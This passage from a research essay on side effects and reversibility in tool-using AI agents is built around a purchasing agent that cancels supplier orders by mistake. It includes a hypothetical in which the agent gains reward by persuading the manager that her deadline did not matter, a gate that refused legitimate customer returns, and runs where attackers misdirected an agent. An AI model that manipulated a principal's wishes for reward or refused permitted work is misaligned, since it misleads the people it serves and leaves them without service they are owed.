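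Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried counting abilities instead of rewards, so that F is the probability that the next person can start their task. In one example, five people may need the key to a mail room, and the agent can leave it in a room open to two of them, a room open to four, or a common area open to all. With α₂ at 5, leaving the key in the second room rather than the first gains 5 · (0.8 − 0.4) = 2 points, enough to offset two extra steps. The agent chose the second room at that weight and the common area when α₂ was 25.

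### Blocked goals and blocked plans

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* distinguishes two ways an agent can limit what others can do. A goal side effect occurs when someone could have reached a goal before the agent acted and no longer can. A policy side effect occurs when the way they were going to reach it no longer works, even if another way does.

In its main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, and neither can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean oil from up to three cells, and a more careful plan makes only the wood unreachable. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by its intended path, so this plan has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

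Across ten test problems, ordinary plans blocked 6 of 27 goals, while plans chosen to preserve goals blocked 1. Ordinary plans also spoiled 40 of the 52 courses of action others might have followed, compared with 11 for plans chosen to protect them. Planning to preserve goals took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, while ordinary planning took about half a second.

Klassen and colleagues also tried minimizing the number of facts that differ from the starting state, a simple form of returning to a similar state. These plans still blocked 4 goals and spoiled 33 courses of action. In one problem, the plan changed only 2 facts, compared with 6 for the ordinary plan, but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, so a state closer to the original can still be worse for the people in it.

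The distinction fits the suppliers well. B's contact, who gave up the lorry, can book another, so the cancellation spoiled a plan but not a goal. The purchasing firm is in the same position if C's goods were standard bolts, which it can buy elsewhere, but it has lost its goal if they were the last gearbox. However, the definition suits traders less well than beavers in one respect, because it counts a goal as achievable only if the agent can reach it through its own actions, and a buyer can't complete a purchase without a seller.

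### Whose options, and how the agent learns them

In the invented figures for C's sale, the purchasing firm loses 5,000 euros, C gains 1,000 and D gains 700. The total is −3,300, or −5,000 if only losses count. But if the agent's list covers suppliers and their customers and omits the firm, on the assumption that the ordinary reward already accounts for the agent's user, the total is +1,700. The agent is then rewarded for its own mistake unless the ordinary reward does include the firm's loss.

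The more common problem is people who aren't on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent might disrupt the world further to preserve the goals it knows about, at the expense of goals it doesn't. The purchasing agent doesn't know about B's contact or D's customer. Also, not every option deserves protection. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a deer's option to eat the vegetable garden, and B's new ability to undercut A may be another.

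Someone also has to supply the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong distribution over them can make the agent harmful, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, with no obvious way to convert between them. Their formula can also reward an agent for never finishing, because it penalizes harm to others only at the end. They prove that this doesn't happen with the averaged score if every step gives the agent a negative reward, rewards aren't discounted and the agent has some way to finish.

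In both sets of experiments, the other people act only after the agent has finished, but C sold the goods while the agent was still working.

### A reward for changing what people want

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues fix the value functions in advance, so their agents can't gain by altering them. An agent that deals with real people would probably keep updating its estimate of what they want, and it could then gain by altering that estimate. The following example is an illustration, not an experimental result.

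Suppose the manager at the purchasing firm values delivery by Friday at 10 points and later delivery at 0. C's goods are gone. The agent can find another supplier in time, which loses it 4 points, or persuade her that Friday never mattered, which loses it 1 point. If α₂ is 1 and her wishes are measured afterwards, the agent earns 10 − 4 = 6 for finding a supplier and 10 − 1 = 9 for persuading her.

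Judging the result by her original wishes removes the incentive to persuade her, because persuasion then earns −1. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If a customer postpones and she no longer needs the goods on Friday, the agent would still pay to rush them. Accepting only changes the agent didn't cause would solve this, but the designer would then need a model of what she would have wanted without the agent, which again means choosing a baseline.

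Counting abilities offers some protection, because whether she can get the goods by Friday doesn't depend on whether she wants them. But if the agent updates the weights on those abilities, it could still gain by persuading her that the ones it destroyed were unimportant.

The table applies each definition to the three suppliers.

| Definition | What somebody has to supply | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
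|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an equivalent state | which differences matter, and to whom | undone | undone if B's lost trust and the forwarded copy don't matter | undone only if C can supply equivalent goods |
| Guaranteed return, others act by chance | the possible responses, and fresh chances at each attempt | undone | undone if repeated corrections eventually reach everyone | undone in the end, at unlimited cost |
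| Guaranteed return, others have aims | what each party wants | undone | probably undone, since B wants the sale | undone at a price that C and D can raise |
| Guaranteed return, others are opponents | nothing about their aims | undone only if the agent can delete the email itself | not undone | not undone |
| The agent's own options preserved | a set of goals for the agent | no loss | misses the harm to B's contact | registers that the agent can't buy C's goods |
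| Other people's options preserved | a list of people, their goals and weights | no loss | registers the contact's spoiled plan if the contact is on the list | registers the firm's loss if the firm is on the list |

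## Compensation and held messages in tool-using agents

Engineers dealt with actions that nobody could take back long before anyone built a purchasing agent. Database designers found ways to compensate for such actions without restoring the earlier state, and designers of crash-proof systems held messages back until they no longer expected to withdraw them. Both methods apply to the cancelled order, but each has a limit that depends on the suppliers.

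### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of changes that the system makes either completely or not at all. Moving 50 euros between two accounts takes two changes, and no other user should see the accounts when only one change has been made. Databases commonly ensure this by locking the records until the transaction finishes. That is tolerable for a few milliseconds, but a travel booking that takes hours cannot lock the records of an airline, a hotel and a railway.

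In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into steps that each take effect at once. They called the result a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to groups of language-model agents. With T for a step and K for its compensation, a saga is the sequence

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Kₙ, …, K₂, K₁

If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for all the earlier steps, starting with the most recent. For example, if the system books a hotel and then a train, but the flight booking fails, it cancels the train and then the hotel.

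Without locks, other people can see and use the result of a step before the saga ends. If a saga has booked a hotel's last room, a traveller who asks for it at noon is turned away, and cancelling the booking at one o'clock comes too late for her. Chang and Geng promise either a completed workflow or a "coherently compensated return to the original state". That promise holds only if the state excludes what others did in the meantime. Their system works out what to compensate from a graph of dependencies between operations, but the graph covers only the agents' own operations, so it could record the email to supplier C but not C's sale to D.

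Gray (1981) had already compared a transaction to a contract, with a wedding as the example. The law annuls a contract only if it was illegal in the first place. Otherwise, the parties adjust a bad contract through compensating transactions, which may include going to court. The contract comparison fits the suppliers better than the travel booking does, because a party to a contract can dispute what would make up for the mistake.

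### What a compensation should achieve

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers transactions that appeared correct in the database but that people later recognize as mistakes for outside reasons. The cancellation is one of these, since it was a valid message in the mail system. By the time anyone notices the mistake, other transactions may have used its results.

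Under their condition, a compensation succeeds if two histories that begin in the same state also end in the same state. The first history contains the mistaken transaction, the transactions that depended on it, and the compensation. The second contains only the dependent transactions.

Suppose a bank wrongly credits 50 euros to an account that holds 100, and later takes the 50 euros back.

| What happens in between | Balance after the bank takes back 50 | Balance without the wrong credit |
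|---|---|---|
| The customer withdraws 30 | 70 | 70 |
| The bank adds 10 percent interest | 115 | 110 |
| The customer withdraws 120, which the bank would have refused at a balance of 100 | −20 | 100 |

In the first row, the compensation succeeds even though the balance never returns to 100, and the customer's withdrawal stands, as it should. This is an important advantage of the condition over reachability, which would count the withdrawal as a failure to return to the original state. In the second row, the bank has to take back 55 euros instead of 50. Korth and colleagues allow for such cases, since their model covers several types of correct compensation, from a traditional undo to transactions written for one application.

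The withdrawal in the third row is harder to correct. The customer could make it only because of the mistake, so the bank can't reach the right balance unless it gets the 120 euros back.

Supplier C's sale is of this kind, and whether the condition detects the problem depends on how the modeller describes the sale. Suppose the modeller treats it as a fixed step, "C sells the goods to D". After the cancellation, the sale and the correction, the order stands and D has the goods. The same is true in the second history, which contains only the sale, so the correction counts as a complete success. But C would not have resold the goods without the cancellation message, so the comparison is with a history that would not have happened, in which C sells goods it has already promised to the purchasing firm.

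The modeller could instead describe C's rule, "sell the goods if no order stands". In a history without the cancellation, C follows the rule and keeps the goods, so the histories no longer match and the correction fails the test, as it should. But the modeller then has to know C's rule, which requires the same forecast of other people's behaviour that the inaction rollout needed. Nobody at the purchasing firm has a copy of that rule, whereas a bank's database has the rule against overdrafts written in its program.

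### Holding a message back

A program that runs on several computers can recover from a crash by going back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Messages between its own parts cause no lasting trouble, because the sender and receiver can go back together.

A bank's program can't undo a cash machine payout by returning to an earlier checkpoint, because its records would then show no withdrawal while the customer still had the money. A system that may roll back must therefore hold each output until it will never need to return to a point before that output. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to first save enough information, such as a new checkpoint or a log of everything the program has received, to rebuild the state that produced the output if the program later crashes.

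With email, the firm can delay sending. Suppose the agent's cancellation stays in the firm's outbox for thirty minutes. After twenty minutes, the agent finds its mistake and deletes the message. None of the suppliers receives it, so A has nothing to ignore, B has nothing to forward and C has no reason to sell. Deleting the message restores the earlier state, apart from the firm's logs, much as an agent can return to an earlier state in a gridworld.

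The hold must also cover everything that depends on the message. If the agent cancels three orders and places a replacement order with a fourth supplier, it must hold all four emails together. If it sends the replacement order at once and then deletes the held cancellations, the firm will have bought everything twice. Colleagues can also act on the decision while the emails are held. If the firm's system already shows the orders as cancelled, someone in the warehouse may reassign the shelf space.

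*Task-State Governance* describes a related safeguard for agents that operate ordinary applications. Each task has a counter that goes up when the user pauses the agent or revises the task. If the agent then proposes an action it prepared under the old number, the system discards the proposal before it reaches any application. *Task-State Governance* acknowledges that this does nothing about actions the system has already dispatched.

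### The cost of waiting

A crash-recovery system holds output until its log is safely on disk. An agent holding a message has no comparable signal for when to release it, because no saved file can guarantee that nobody will find a mistake tomorrow. Whoever sets the length of the hold must therefore guess how quickly mistakes will be found.

The following figures are invented. One cancellation email in 200 is a mistake, and each mistake that is sent costs the firm 5,000 euros on average. Every twenty minutes, the firm finds half of the mistakes it has not yet found. Holding every cancellation for twenty minutes then saves 5,000/200 · 1/2 = 12.50 euros per email, and another twenty minutes saves a further 6.25. If each twenty minutes of delay costs 8 euros per email, perhaps because suppliers keep packing goods that nobody will accept, the firm should wait for the first twenty minutes but not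 the second.

This assumes that people find mistakes just as fast while the message is on hold. That is plausible if the agent checks its work or a manager looks through the outbox. But firms discover some mistakes only because a supplier phones to check, and a supplier can't question an email it hasn't received, so the hold delays the message without helping anyone catch those mistakes. Some messages also lose their purpose if they wait. A cancellation meant to stop a lorry from leaving at five o'clock is useless if it is sent at ten past.

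Delaying a message no longer helps once it has been delivered, even if nobody has opened it. Once supplier A's mail server accepts the email, a copy is on a computer that the purchasing firm does not control, and ordinary internet mail has no command for deleting it. Some mail systems let users recall unread messages within one organization, because the same administrator runs both mailboxes. Across two firms, a recall is only a request, and it works only if A's system is set up to act on it. The "undo send" button in some mail programs avoids this problem by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it.

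A message that A hasn't opened may already have had an effect. A's phone could have displayed its first line, or a program that reads incoming orders could have processed it.

### How agent software classifies actions

Most designers of recent agent software have focused on classifying actions by how people could recover from them, but software that actually carries out the recovery is rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, and only 27 provide any way of rolling something back. The survey covers selected work rather than the whole field. Its count of 27 also combines three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider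 the last even rarer, so the count overstates how much of this research would help with supplier C.

Restoring what the firm controls is the easier part. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before it overwrites a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. According to the paper, these snapshots make every action inside the system's own domain reversible, but this guarantee does not cover sent emails or published messages.

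*Revisable by Design* also accounts for effects on the outside world by sorting actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action can leave the world acceptable under the user's new instructions. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that is too burdensome. The paper classes a sent email as compensable, with a correction as the compensation.

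The main result in *Revisable by Design* is that no planner can avoid the cost of compensating once the agent has acted. This follows directly from the definitions. Changing the tools or the workflow does help, for instance by deferring irreversible steps, as holding a message does. The paper also rates each task by the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. A purchasing agent with ten tools, all but email in those two classes, would score 0.9 even if most of its actions were sending emails.

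In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, users changed their instructions while the agent was working. An agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting step did about as well as one that restarted, and it discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated, with classes assigned in advance, so the result is little evidence of whether real recipients would accept a correction.

*POLAR* describes a stricter gate, which checks whether actions can be undone before it lets the agent act. A person lists in advance which tools can undo which others. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for any effects it leaves behind, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything below 0.80. It therefore refuses outgoing email and handing a customer over to a human member of staff, which both score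 0, although it is odd for a safety rule to discourage the handover.

The gate had mixed results in simulated customer service. It raised the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. The best results came from airline bookings, where four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points. In retail, the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had refused many returns and exchanges there that customers may have been entitled to request. Across all runs, 833 of the 1,745 refusals were due to an effect on the outside world.

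The reversibility scores probably did not produce the airline gains. In one variation, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The gains may have come from refusing more changes.

The system from *Task-State Governance* had a command for restoring the protected state, and it restored that state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two ordinary agents using the same model never restored it, in 3 trials for one and 5 for the other, because they had no such command.

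### A registry with an observer condition

Waghmare and Sufi make observers part of the definition. For an exact restoration they require three things:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent responsible can write it back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A cancellation email still in the outbox meets all three conditions. Supplier A's copy, though unopened, fails the third because A has received it, and it normally fails the second too. Keeping a perfect record of the email satisfies only the first.

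The 536 tools in the registry come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | the three conditions above | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an accepted equivalent | ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
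| R3, hard to recover | a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57 percent) are in the least reversible class. A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. Any tool that the registry doesn't recognize counts as R4. An organization may lower a tool's class if it arranges a backup and confirms it before each call, except for disclosures, because a backup can't make readers forget what they have read.

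These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi checked them by reviewing 150 tools and rating 148. His ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in 6. He was a co-author, and 139 of his ratings were AI proposals that he approved in batches. At least one proposal was plainly wrong because it didn't account for a search tool's ability to write to a file. The 51 percent match rate therefore doesn't measure how accurate either set of labels is.

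Of the 31 tools the registry had put in R1, the review left only one there. It moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and 5 to irreversible, partly because it made different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it. By contrast, it left 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools where they were. Of the labels, exact restoration seems to depend most on assumptions about other people.

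Tool developers can already attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the registry's classes. No combination of hints translates into "compensable", so the results differed for all 13 tools that the registry labels that way.

Other people can observe an agent even when it only reads, because a request for a web page reaches whoever runs the server, and the address can carry private information. *Revisable by Design* lists fetching a web page among the actions that change nothing. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead raises a call to R4 if the agent has already read data and the call could send some of it to an unapproved destination.

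They tried this rule on recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 47 runs, an attacker had succeeded in misdirecting the agent, and in 29 of those they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. All of the difference came from treating web requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have led to only nine more approval requests than the simple one (1,904 against 1,895). But the recordings can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

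### Undoing over a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether several kinds of undo work. In the simplest test, an agent edits a text file, and then a colleague may edit it too. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third merges the texts to remove the agent's edit and keep everything else. Each result in the table was the same for four versions of the file.

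| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | original file back | original file back | original file back |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | colleague's work lost | stops and changes nothing | agent's edit gone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | colleague's work lost | stops and changes nothing | stops and changes nothing |

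The reachability measure would favour the wrong method. In the second row, restoring the saved copy brings back exactly the earlier file, so the unreachability penalty is 0, whereas the merged file differs from the earlier one because it contains the colleague's paragraph. Under the condition of Korth and colleagues, the merge is the better method, because it produces the file that would exist if only the colleague had edited it, with her paragraph and nothing of the agent's.

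A database test is harder for both. The agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it. Dropping the table, which is the obvious way to undo its creation, restores the database to its original state and destroys the colleague's row. Without the agent's mistake, she would have had no table to add the row to, so a history without the mistake contains no row either. Her insertion depended on the table, as C's sale depended on the cancellation. The two-history comparison can therefore approve an undo that deletes work for which she may have no other copy. (Causal-consistent reversibility would require her to take the row out first.)

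The worst result came from Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work. The agent made a commit, or recorded change, and then a colleague made another. The standard undo command takes back the latest commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. In another Git test, the command restored the files but lost the markers for a merge in progress, so even the label R1 needs a condition.

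A check before the undo prevented these losses by blocking it if somebody else had since worked on the same material. This protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person deals with it. More selective methods did better in some cases. When the agent had changed one row of a database and a colleague later changed another, a reverse update restored the agent's row and left hers alone. If she had changed the same row, the update did nothing because the row no longer held the agent's value.

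These tests also qualify the promise in *Parallax*. Restoring a file from a snapshot can do damage even when the file is wholly under the firm's control, because it may erase work that other employees have done since. D's purchase is later work in the same sense. Taking the goods back from D without asking would restore C's shelf but harm D.

Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims, not to estimate how often recovery fails. The 32 database and Git observations come from 16 scenarios with two text samples each, all on artificial files. The colleague always acted after the agent had finished and before the undo began, so the experiments didn't test simultaneous writes. No outsider observed anything either, so the experiments support the third condition only indirectly, by showing how much harm a later writer can suffer even inside one organization.

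Whether an action can be undone can depend as much on the circumstances of recovery as on the action itself. In another of their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Assigning "close tab" a single reversibility class would therefore be wrong in some cases.

### Is a sent email compensable or irreversible?

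The schemes disagree about the action that started this example.

| Scheme | Its answer for a sent email | What the answer assumes about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisable by Design* | compensable, by a correction | reads and accepts the correction before doing anything that it can't repair |
| *Task-State Governance* | compensable, for a mistaken notification | responds to the second message, though perhaps not completely |
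| Chang and Geng | compensable if the workflow includes a compensating action | cancels as reliably as a booking system |
| *POLAR* | irreversible, score 0 | can't be relied on to help reverse anything |
| Waghmare and Sufi | irreversible if the sender meant to deliver the content to outsiders | has learned something that no deletion can remove |
| *Parallax* | may not be reversible | nothing |

The assumption behind "compensable" holds for supplier A, who reads both emails together. It nearly holds for B, since a correction removes most of a false message's effect, according to the evidence on continued influence. It is false for C, whom "irreversible" describes correctly, but that label would also be given to A's harmless email. If the agent must choose a label before sending, no label can do better, because the agent cannot yet tell the three suppliers apart.

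The content of the message matters at least as much as the recipient. A correction can address the cancellation because it was false, but no further message makes up for the email that revealed A's price, because that email was true. A scheme that puts every email in one class will be too lenient about secrets or too strict about mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi treat all intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, which is right for the price but, for the cancellation, ignores a remedy that works for two suppliers out of three.

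Limiting the rule to intended disclosure also leaves a gap. If a tool changes something and notifies people only incidentally, the registry classifies it by how well someone can reverse the change. Suppose the agent cancels the order on C's website, and the website emails C automatically. The action might count as restorable or compensable because someone can switch the order status back, while an email from the agent with the same news would count as irreversible, even though C sells the goods in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

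The choice of label makes less difference in practice than the table suggests. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested asks for approval for any action rated R2 or higher, so it would stop the cancellation under either label unless the firm had approved a budget for compensable actions. The choice of overall design matters more. An agent built on *Revisable by Design* would send the email and correct it if necessary, whereas the gate in *POLAR* would block it.

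A delayed email falls between these positions. The registry's records have an optional field for an undo window, the time during which an action can still be reversed. A tool that queues a cancellation for thirty minutes could declare such a window, and the firm could apply the policy for restorable actions, which is to act and then notify. The manager would get the notice before the suppliers received the email. If she doesn't read the notice within thirty minutes, the email goes out and the window closes.
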